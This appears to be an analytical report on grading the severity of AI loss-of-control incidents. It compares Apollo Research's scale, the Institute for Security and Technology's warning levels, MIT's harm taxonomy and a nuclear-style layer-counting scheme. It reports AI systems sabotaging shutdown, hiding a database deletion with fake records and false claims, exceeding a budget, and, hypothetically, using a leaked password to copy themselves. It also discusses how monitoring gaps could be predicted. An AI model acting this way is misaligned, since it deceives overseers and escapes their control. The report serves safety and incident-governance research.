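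The argument about reversible threats is that a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic could then limit the harm. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one attempt in ten is then 89%, and staff could undo the earlier ones. If a single success does permanent damage, later chances to catch the model help much less, because the first attempt has an 80% chance of going unnoticed.

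The 89% figure also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of detection. A model that knew which activity was unmonitored could avoid detection much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring.

For irreversible threats, Anthropic focuses on two pathways, self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment, and argues that it would probably detect and mitigate both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a blog post also called *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that Anthropic would probably find an internal deployment large enough to meet the company's definition. He rejects the argument about self-exfiltration. He sees no reason to presume that the escape of Anthropic's most capable internal model would not be "quite bad", and he suspects that the argument relies partly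 on a high threshold for what counts as harm.

Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. This is stronger evidence against the claim about irreversible threats than against the one about reversible threats, because staff can still repair a poisoned dataset after a late review but cannot bring back weights that a model has already copied elsewhere.

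Anthropic could shut down an internal deployment more easily than an escaped copy. An internal deployment therefore belongs in the irreversible category mainly because of what it might do before anyone finds it, such as helping a model escape.

Three METR researchers reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

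The review therefore checks Anthropic's reasoning more than its evidence. For example, reviewers who had only the report could question Anthropic's estimate of how quickly its staff could contain an escaped model, but they could not test it.

### What recovery would take

Recovery is likely to be much harder if it starts late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the threat. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and hold regular exercises to test how they would escalate an incident. They also want governments to improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources, which would help responders find the machines a system was using.

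Responders also need to know who is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government might ask a foreign developer for help if the developer's agents had escaped, but might retaliate if a foreign state had sent them. The harm would continue while officials tried to find out which had happened.

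If ordinary containment failed, the remaining options would be extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. The paper examines three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system.

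None of the three countermeasures is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a news summary of the paper. All three involve great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and serious practical barriers, and they could provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet is so distributed that shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences.

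Even a response that worked might achieve only the first kind of recovery. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth might stop the AI system by destroying the computers it runs on. But it would also destroy equipment that people need to repair the damage, and might leave them with fewer choices than the AI system had left them. An internet shutdown would destroy less equipment, but copies of the system could survive on disconnected machines and resume when the network returned. And if people used a powerful tool AI against the rogue system, they would have to keep control of that tool too.

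A severity estimate should include the harm caused by the response. Otherwise, an incident that a government ended in two days by wrecking its own power grid would appear less severe than one that took two weeks to end without any such damage.

### Is irreversibility a useful category?

Some losses are plainly permanent from the start, such as a death or the publication of a secret. But analysts often won't know whether they can remove an AI system until they have tried. This partly supports the objection that people can identify irreversible events only afterwards, when it is too late for the label to help.

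Analysts could use probabilities in the meantime, although the result may be very sensitive to them. Suppose that on the first day of the data-centre theft, analysts see a 90% chance of removing the agents in ten days, after a loss of $2 million, and a 10% chance of never removing them. With a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss is about $245 million, nearly all of it from the chance of never removing them. Nobody could reliably tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance on the first day, but using 5% instead would lower the expected loss to about $124 million.

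An incident register could instead record which of the four kinds of recovery people have achieved, and when. An entry such as "stopped on day 4, data not restored after 30 days" requires no prediction. It would also remain accurate if somebody found an old backup a year later, whereas "irreversible" would be wrong.

Others might object that irreversibility is only a matter of cost and time. With enough of both, people could rebuild almost any computer system. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this, since their 2026 definition puts extremely costly recovery alongside impossible recovery. In the data-centre theft, recovery could be possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose the country could remove the agents by closing every data centre for a week, at a cost of $600 million a day. The closure would cost $4.2 billion and prevent a theft worth $2.43 billion, so the country would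 sensibly leave the agents where they were, and the theft would be permanent.

A theft three times as large would be worth $7.3 billion, and the country should pay for the shutdown. The severity would then be the cost of the shutdown, about $4.2 billion, plus whatever the agents stole first. The cheapest effective remedy therefore limits how severe a permanent event can be, as long as the country can afford the remedy and uses it. This supports the objection for most damage to property, but not for deaths or for a system that can prevent people from carrying out the remedy.

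Finally, many irreversible events are trivial. If an agent sends a rude email to a customer, nobody can unsend it, but an apology may be enough. A scale that added points for irreversibility would overrate the email's severity. The formula avoids this by weighing permanent harm according to how bad it is. Apollo Research instead puts persistence on a separate axis. Lost options need to be weighed in the same way as other permanent harms, since some matter little. For example, a ministry that can no longer send faxes has lost an option it would probably never have used.

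Small permanent losses can still add up. A firm might let an AI system rewrite one minor program a day in a form that its staff cannot follow. Each rewrite would score close to zero, because the staff could manage without that program. But after several years, they might be unable to run the firm without the system. Analysts therefore have to grade such a series of changes as a whole.

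## What do the existing severity scales measure?

Three organisations have published scales that could grade a loss of control. Apollo Research sorts such events into three degrees by cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels measure how far the world has moved towards losing control of AI. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates the harm in reported AI incidents. The three scales serve different purposes, and they give the idle system on its rented servers very different ratings.

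### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues place events on two axes, severity and persistence. They measure persistence by how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and how hard it is to halt the harmful process it has already started. They compare halting that process to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up.

The mildest degree is Deviation, which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are hard but possible to contain. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports can barely operate, and recovery is slow even after people take the systems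 offline. Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The researchers used economic damage to place scenarios on the axes. Their graph therefore shows only the 12 scenarios that were concrete enough to price. They convert dollars into a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

Each score is the base-10 logarithm of a cost in dollars, expressed as a percentage of the logarithm of the highest cost on the scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so it is 6 for $1 million. The top of the scale is $550 trillion, which has a logarithm of about 14.74. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which has a logarithm of about 9.15 and therefore scores 62 (9.15 ÷ 14.74 × 100). The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs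 $30 billion and scores 71.

| Economic damage | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | Deviation |
| $1,000 | 20 | Deviation |
| $23 million | 50 | Deviation |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | Boundary |
| $30 billion | 71 | Bounded |
| $1 trillion | 81 | Bounded |
| $550 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points, so a $30 billion cyber incident and human extinction fit on one graph. But the scores are easy to misread. A score of 50 means $23 million in damage and a score of 100 means $550 trillion, so the first event is far less than half as bad as the second. The scores also depend on the dollar value assigned to the top of the scale. If that value were ten times higher, the boundary would fall from 62 to 58, although the events would stay in the same order.

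### One estimate for both axes

The scenarios rarely included enough detail to estimate a separate dollar figure for persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same figure for severity and persistence. They argue that harms which take longer to interrupt usually cost more, and cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. They accept that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

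As a result, every scenario has the same score on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. This matters most for persistent events with low costs. For example, the agents that nobody can ever remove steal $200,000 worth of computing a day from a country's data centres. Over ten years they steal $730 million worth, which scores 60 on both axes and makes the theft a Deviation. A Deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, but this theft is impossible to stop. If the analyst counts 100 years instead, the theft scores 67 and becomes a Bounded loss of control, which is still supposed to be containable.

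The opposite error is also possible. A trading system that lost $50 billion of pension savings in ten minutes before someone shut it down would score 73 for persistence.

Scoring persistence separately would correct both numbers, but these events would still not fit any of the three degrees, which run from mild and easy to stop to terrible and impossible to stop. The permanent theft, for example, is fairly mild but impossible to stop.

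### Where Apollo's boundaries come from

The lower boundary comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security identified the incidents that most threatened the country. The department set a minimum loss for an incident to count as a national-level event. The minimum was $100 million for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

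The choice of threshold affects how an event is classified. Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a power grid and causes $500 million of damage. If a human hacker had done this, the loss would be well over the American threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure, but on Apollo's scale it is a Deviation. The lower threshold, adjusted in the same way, would put the upper limit of a Deviation at about $140 million, or 55 points.

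The 12 scenarios don't show where the boundary should be. None falls in the lowest band, and the least costly is about 21 times the boundary, so any boundary below $30 billion would fit them equally well. Stix and colleagues infer from the empty band that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, including the AI incidents that had happened by late 2025. This inference seems weak because people who write such scenarios usually want to warn of disasters and have little reason to describe smaller incidents, such as a wiped database.

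Their better argument draws on the EU Code of Practice, which classes loss of control as a systemic risk. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one wiped database is very unlikely to have that effect. They also acknowledge that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, for which Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition, so their figure is only illustrative. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction, but Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. If people survived in comfort but could never again overrule the AI systems that governed them, there might be no economic damage to enter in the formula.

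*The Loss of Control Playbook* acknowledges most of these limits. It calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and describes the graph as experimental. It suggests that others could measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing, though this would need much more research. It also notes that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to price. The researchers expect later work to divide the Bounded category, whose most expensive events could cost nearly 400,000 times as much as its cheapest.

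### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which during the Cold War watched for signs of an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The Institute proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to be aligned
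- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is the wrong one
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned as people use it

The warning level depends on which of these behaviours people have observed, and where.

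| Level | What the level requires, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Several research findings about the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, High | Consistent incidents across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
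| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or autonomous pursuit of misaligned goals with cascading effects |

The level can therefore rise because researchers found more evidence, a behaviour spread, or someone was hurt. If a second laboratory confirmed an earlier finding, the level could rise from 1 to 2 even if no AI system had changed.

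Two of the Institute's examples show how this affects the ranking. In controlled experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That result alone would justify only Level 1. Researchers in another study found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. The Institute treats this as goal misgeneralisation, because the models learned to complete code without making it secure. The flaws appear across many projects, so they seem to meet the description of Level 3. Insecure code would then rank above a model that stops people from switching it off. That order is defensible for a warning system, which should respond to what is already happening in real use, but it would be strange for a severity scale.

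The wiped database fits both Level 2 and Level 4. According to the Institute, the coding agent made more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute calls the incident isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But it also finds signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case and a similar one. The description of Level 4 includes three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, but also widespread incidents. It is unclear whether Level 4 requires all of these or any one of them.

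One defence is that the Institute never meant to grade single events. Its stated models are the UK's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, which describe a general situation. It also declines to say which level the world is at now. The Institute acknowledges that by Level 4 such systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so a warning at that level might come too late.

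### Thirteen kinds of harm

The third scale, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. It lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model reads the reports and assigns the ratings.

Ten of the 13 categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They are physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, malicious content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. No category is for loss of control, because the scale builds on CSET's work, and CSET's definition of AI harm, as given by the AI Incident Database, requires an entity that experienced the harm.

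For a survey of experts, the research group MIT FutureTech published full definitions of the levels in the ten original categories. The tracker's current definitions may differ in detail. An event that kills between one and 99 people is Substantial, and one that kills up to a million is Severe. The financial levels leave a gap between Severe, which ends at $10 billion, and Catastrophic, which begins at $100 billion. Apollo's cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, falls in that gap.

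On the MIT scale, the category closest to loss of control is probably democratic norms, where an authoritarian takeover is Severe and a global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" is Catastrophic. A coup by a president using loyal AI systems would get a high rating, even though some definitions of loss of control exclude it. A rater might also give a high rating to the rule of a benevolent AI system that nobody can overrule, if it had replaced democratic institutions. The scale can therefore cover some of the disempowerment that Apollo leaves out. But raters score one incident at a time, so they would miss a gradual loss of control through thousands of small acts of delegation.

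Outside its harm scale, the tracker also sorts incidents by type of risk, and raters would presumably file an escape under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the data in which 314 of 1,498 incidents fall into that category. But the category doesn't indicate how severe an incident was. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*, which assesses effects on national security, also records how autonomous a system was. But an autonomous system can still be under human control, like a warehouse robot that works alone all night but stops when told to.

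Combining the categories into one rating is also hard. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, says a level in one category is not necessarily equivalent to the same level in another. Yet MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when an event caused several kinds of harm, which treats the levels as comparable. Under that rule, a privacy breach affecting two million people would get the same rating as an event that killed 500,000.

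### The same escape on three scales

The table compares the scales and shows how each would rate the idle system, which has defeated every attempt to switch it off but has harmed nobody.

| Scale | What it scores | Who could apply it? | Would two raters agree? | Rating of the idle system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Economic damage | Anyone with a credible cost estimate | Roughly on the score, but perhaps not on the degree | None |
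| Institute for Security and Technology | Evidence, spread and harm | Someone who can see research and incidents across the industry | Doubtful | Probably Level 4 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Harm in 13 categories | Anyone with good incident reports | Often, but less so for qualitative harms | Negligible in every category |

Apollo's formula cannot score the idle system because the system has done no damage and zero has no logarithm. The formula also gives tiny losses odd, negative scores. When Claude Opus 5 got round its research budget and made $0.06 worth of unauthorised requests, the damage would have scored about minus 8. The verbal definitions do not cover the idle system either, because it is too hard to contain to be a Deviation and has done too little damage to be a Bounded loss of control.

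The Institute's scale rates the idle system higher than the other scales do. The system operates outside its limits and actively undermines the mechanisms meant to stop it, which matches one of the descriptions of Level 4. It would not reach Level 5, because both descriptions of that level require harm at scale or cascading effects. Level 4 is a sensible alarm for an escape that people know about, but if nobody had noticed the escape, the level would not have changed.

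On the MIT scale, the idle system would get the same rating as an incident that was never dangerous, because Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm. An earlier CSET scale, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, also counted near misses. An agent that almost opened a dam could get a high rating on it, but the idle system might not, because it has not come close to hurting anyone.

Analysts would probably agree most often on Apollo's scores, because the formula shrinks their disagreements. If one analyst's cost estimate is twice another's, their scores differ by only two points. But two points can change the degree when a score is near the boundary, and Stix and colleagues thought some scenarios were too uncertain for a single estimate to be meaningful. The Institute's levels depend on words such as "widespread" and "isolated", which two analysts could easily read differently.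 Few people outside the AI companies could see enough incidents to judge how widespread a behaviour was.

More evidence is available about MIT's ratings, but it is mixed. In early spot-checks, Mylius found the language model's rating might differ from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. Two levels is the difference between Minor and Severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. But another of its pages, *How is AI harming us?*, says nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

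People who use a harm scale to make decisions can add a separate test for lost control. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The framework uses MIT's harm categories and normally requires a Severe or Catastrophic rating. But it also requires immediate escalation whenever a developer loses control of an AI system, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The researchers based this exception on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

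The idle system would pass this test on the first day if its developer could not stop it. But the test is yes-or-no, so a ten-minute escape would get the same answer as one that spread around the world.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. In the only one they classed as loss of control, a coding agent researched a volunteer software maintainer and publicly attacked him after he rejected its proposed change. Under the framework, this was an "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, rather than an "escalate". The loss-of-control test evidently did not apply. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it would have been hard to establish whether any developer had lost control.

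## Would a nuclear event scale work for AI?

Most failures at nuclear plants release nothing and injure nobody, but some come much closer to disaster than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's scale would put all of these harmless failures on its lowest level, which covers every incident without reported harm. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) separates them. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990, mainly to help officials explain events to the public. The current rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

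### Seven levels and three criteria

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | A reactor shuts down automatically and normally |
| 1 | Anomaly | A reactor runs for 18 days with its containment spray unavailable |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Davis-Besse, United States, 2002 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation |
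| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

The nuclear scale's designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters judge an event by three criteria and assign the highest level that any of them gives.

The first criterion is the impact on people and the environment. After a large release, raters measure how much radioactive material escaped, converted into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They don't use the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. The second criterion is the state of barriers and controls at the site, which covers cases such as a reactor core melting inside a containment building that stays intact.

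The third criterion is defence in depth, the practice of arranging several layers of protection so that one failure alone does not cause harm. It covers events in which some layers failed but nothing worse happened. Such events only made an accident more likely, so they can score at most Level 3. The cap is lower where less could have gone wrong. If the failure of every safeguard could have caused at most a Level 4 event, the cap is Level 2.

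The IAEA classes a melted core as an "actual consequence" even if the containment holds and nobody outside the site is affected. Its reason is that a melted core makes harm to people outside more likely. That is a reason to call a melted core a hazard, so the classification does not support treating a loss of control as a harm in itself.

### Rating an event that released nothing

At a working power reactor, raters first identify the initiator, an event such as a loss of grid power that disturbs normal operation and makes the safety systems necessary. They then look up the frequency assumed for it in the plant's own safety analysis. An expected initiator happens more than once in 100 years, a possible one between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and an unlikely one less than once in 10,000 years.

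Raters then ask how much remained of the safety function needed if the initiator occurred, such as cooling the fuel. These two answers give a basic rating. The table lists the levels for expected, possible and unlikely initiators, in that order.

| What remained of the safety function | If the initiator happened | If it did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The minimum that the plant's operating rules allow | 1–2, 2–3, 2–3 | 0, 0, 0 |
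| Less than that, but enough to work | 2–3, 2–3, 2–3 | 1–2, 1, 1 |
| Too little to work | 3 or more | 3, 2, 1 |

The IAEA illustrates this with a reactor that has four diesel generators to power its cooling if the grid fails. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is Level 0. It is also Level 0 if one generator fails a routine test while the grid is working. But if staff discovered that all four had been out of action for a month while the reactor was running, the event would probably be Level 3. This is true even if the grid never failed that month, because grid failures are common and nothing else would have prevented an accident during one.

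Raters can then add one level if a single cause could have disabled several safeguards, procedures were inadequate, or the event revealed a poor safety culture. They can add only one level in total, cannot exceed the cap, and must not count a factor that already affected the basic rating. They may lower the rating if a safeguard was unavailable only briefly, such as a few hours for a part that staff test monthly.

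### Forsmark, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

One of the manual's worked examples closely matches what happened at Forsmark in July 2006, though it does not name the plant. An electrical fault cut the reactor off from the grid and caused a voltage surge, which stopped two of the four emergency diesel generators from connecting. The control room lost many of its readings. The other two generators powered more than enough cooling, and after about 20 minutes staff restored power to the affected circuits by hand.

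Losing the grid is an expected initiator, and the operating rules allowed the plant to run on two of its four safety systems for a limited time. The basic rating was therefore Level 1 or 2. Raters chose Level 1 because all the cooling equipment still worked once staff switched the power supply. They then raised the rating to Level 2 because the same surge could easily have disabled all four systems.

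No initiator occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002, but corrosion had eaten through 6 inches of the steel reactor head, leaving three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel to hold back the high-pressure coolant. For hidden defects like this, raters rate the event as if the part had broken, then lower the rating according to how unlikely a break was. Davis-Besse still got Level 3, the highest rating possible for lost safeguards.

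The tsunami of March 2011 struck two nuclear plants at Fukushima. Three reactors at Fukushima Daini lost cooling but avoided a meltdown, and the event was rated Level 3. Fukushima Daiichi released large amounts of radioactive material. The Japanese authorities provisionally rated it Level 4, raised that to Level 5 within a week, and raised it again to Level 7 in April after adding together the releases from three reactors. The two plants' ratings are four levels apart, which nominally means a 10,000-fold difference in severity.

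### Counting safety layers

The IAEA's method for facilities as varied as research reactors, particle accelerators and fuel plants is simpler and easier to adapt to AI. Raters estimate the worst accident that could have happened if every safeguard had failed, then count the independent layers of protection that remained.

| Layers remaining | Worst case is Level 5–7 | Worst case is Level 3–4 | Worst case is Level 1–2 |
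|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A safeguard generally counts as a layer if it fails no more than about once in 100 times it is needed. Two alarms that depend on the same switch count as one layer. Surveillance counts only if someone can act on what it reveals. An event, such as a blocked attempt, is Level 0 if the facility's safety analysis covered that kind of challenge as an expected one and every safeguard worked.

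### An AI version

AI developers use at least five kinds of safeguard that could serve as layers.

| Safeguard | What it should do | When it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Keep the model within its task | The model knowingly goes beyond the task |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent's accounts can change | The agent gains access that nobody granted |
| Isolation | Keep the agent on its assigned machines | The agent can reach other machines |
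| Monitoring | Alert staff in time to act | The alert is missing or too late |
| Shutdown | Stop every copy of the agent | A copy keeps running after staff try to stop it |

These five safeguards would count as at most four layers under the nuclear rules. Monitoring and the off switch would count as one, because monitoring is useless without a way to stop the agent, and staff won't use the switch if they don't know anything is wrong. Trained behaviour might not count as a layer at all. When researchers replayed reported agent incidents, current models often repeated the mistakes. Models presumably fail less often on everyday tasks, but a developer would have to show that the failure rate was near 1%. Without trained behaviour, at most three layers would remain.

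Raters would also need to estimate the worst case. The IAEA bases this on what is physically possible at that kind of facility, even if the safety analysis does not cover it. A research reactor of 1 megawatt or less cannot cause an accident above Level 4 because it contains too little radioactive material. Similarly, a small model that writes product descriptions would have a mild worst case, while a highly capable model with access to its developer's research computers might have the most severe.

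Suppose such a model is working overnight to make some code run faster, on a cluster with no internet connection. It finds an administrator's password that an engineer left in a shared folder, and uses it to start 40 copies of itself on a second cluster with internet access. A monitor raises the alarm after six minutes, and staff stop all the copies within 20. Nothing leaves the company and nobody is hurt.

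The company's permissions and isolation failed, but its monitoring and shutdown, which together count as one layer, held. Because one layer remained and the worst case was Level 5 or above, the event is Level 3. If the model had been less capable, with a worst case of Level 4, the event would be Level 2.

If the second cluster had also lacked an internet connection, isolation would have held well enough to count as a layer, leaving two layers and a rating of Level 2. Leaving a password in a shared folder is poor procedure, which would normally add a level. But the IAEA gives its highest rating for lost safeguards only when one more failure would have caused an accident, so this event would stay at Level 2.

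The idle system on its rented servers is harder to rate. The cap would put it at Level 3 even though no layers remain, the same level as a company that regained control in 20 minutes. That seems wrong, because only the idle system is still a danger.

One alternative is to treat the escape as a release and grade it by what the escaped system could do, just as nuclear raters grade the material released rather than the doses received. Physicists can convert an amount of one radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of another, but nobody has a comparable conversion for AI systems. It may be better to compare the idle escaped system to a melted core inside an intact containment building and give it Level 4 or 5. This would rank the escape above every near miss, but it would also rate it as severely as a death from radiation or the Three Mile Island accident, which the scale's designers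 would have to defend.

### Proposals for AI

Nobody seems to have published a direct adaptation of INES to AI, but several proposals borrow from nuclear safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for federal agencies and national laboratories to set common hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and are modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both of those systems grade how dangerous something is before anything goes wrong, so the proposed levels would complement an event scale but could not replace one. They might also supply the worst-case estimate that the layer-counting method needs.

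*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on American rules for reporting nuclear events, which cover many precursors to large-scale harm, including events that came nowhere near causing it. In 2024, for example, a utility reported that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The paper also cites biological research, where an organism's escape from containment is an incident even if nobody came close to falling ill. These rules determine whether an event is reportable but do not grade it.

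Several definitions of an AI incident also cover near misses or potential harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes "near harm" and another public repository includes events that could cause harm. The escalation framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* treats a near miss as grounds for an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. None of these schemes would distinguish an agent that got past one safeguard from one that got past four.

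*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* grades incidents by the response they justify. A Class 1 incident merits restrictions on critical infrastructure, and a Class 2 incident merits a widespread emergency shutdown. These classes could help emergency planners, but someone must judge an incident's severity before knowing which response it merits. The IAEA keeps these judgments separate and warns against using INES to decide on an emergency response.

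### Safeguards that fail together

Counting layers could be misleading for AI because one cause may defeat several of them. Suppose an agent faces three layers that each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But suppose one in ten failures of the first layer has a cause that also defeats the other two, such as a stolen password that opens the network and turns off the monitor. All three would then fail about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often.

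INES lets raters add a level when failures share a cause, as they did for Forsmark, but one level represents only a factor of ten. An AI scale should probably be stricter and count safeguards as one layer if they depend on the same password, or if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. Many companies would then have only one or two layers, and fairly small failures would rightly get high ratings.

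A more basic difference is that an AI system, unlike nuclear equipment, may work against its safeguards. INES excludes security events and malicious acts. An AI scale that copied this rule could leave out deliberate escapes, which are among the events it most needs to cover. The scale could instead exclude attacks by people, which are misuse, and include attempts by the AI system itself to get around its safeguards.

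The standard for counting a safeguard as a layer would also have to change, because a safeguard that rarely fails in ordinary use may fail often against an agent that is trying to defeat it. Raters could require that a safeguard first withstand testers playing a hostile model. If about 300 independent attempts to defeat it all failed, raters could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. David Rein's exercise suggests that Anthropic's monitoring would not have met this standard in early 2026, at least against an attacker whose reasoning it could not read.

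### No agreed design basis

A nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of accidents that its safety systems must be able to handle. Safety analyses for power reactors follow a common international practice, so raters in different countries can agree on which initiating events are expected. AI developers have no common practice for safety analysis.

INES rates an event partly by how often the plant's own analysis assumed it would happen. If an AI scale copied the reactor table, a developer that had called escape attempts unlikely would get Level 2 for the first one, even if every safeguard worked, while a competitor that had expected such attempts every day would get Level 0 for the same event. Developers could therefore lower their ratings by predicting frequent escape attempts.

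Rating a surprise more highly makes some sense because it shows that the developer misjudged its model. But the layer-counting method suits AI better because it needs only a list of expected challenges, not an estimate of how often each will happen. A regulator could write one list for all developers. People would still dispute the worst-case estimate, and a mistake in it could change the rating by two levels.

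### Critics of the nuclear scale

INES has faced criticism even within the nuclear industry. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, compared the ratings with what the events cost. It found that Fukushima would have needed a level of 10.6 to fit the relationship between rating and cost, and that some Level 3 events belonged at Level 2. Fukushima and Chernobyl also share the top rating, although Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

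An AI scale would need even more levels at the top. If one death is Level 4 and each further level is ten times worse, the death of everyone alive would be roughly Level 14. Adding levels is easy, but people who know INES might then mistake a Level 7 AI event for the worst possible one.

David Smythe, who proposed a rival scale, argues in *Nuclear accidents* that the official wording plays accidents down. He objects that "defence in depth" has become a euphemism for the failure of safety systems. His own scale is continuous, like the magnitude scale for earthquakes:

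magnitude = log10(20 × R)

R is the radioactivity released into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. Chernobyl scores 8.0, Three Mile Island 7.9 and Fukushima 7.5. INES ranks Fukushima above Three Mile Island, so even with a precise formula, people can still disagree about how to convert different substances into one unit. The formula also gives no useful score to an event that released nothing. Forsmark and Davis-Besse would both get zero, as would every AI near miss on a similar scale. A continuous scale might work for the damage from AI accidents, but lost safeguards would still need a separate grade.

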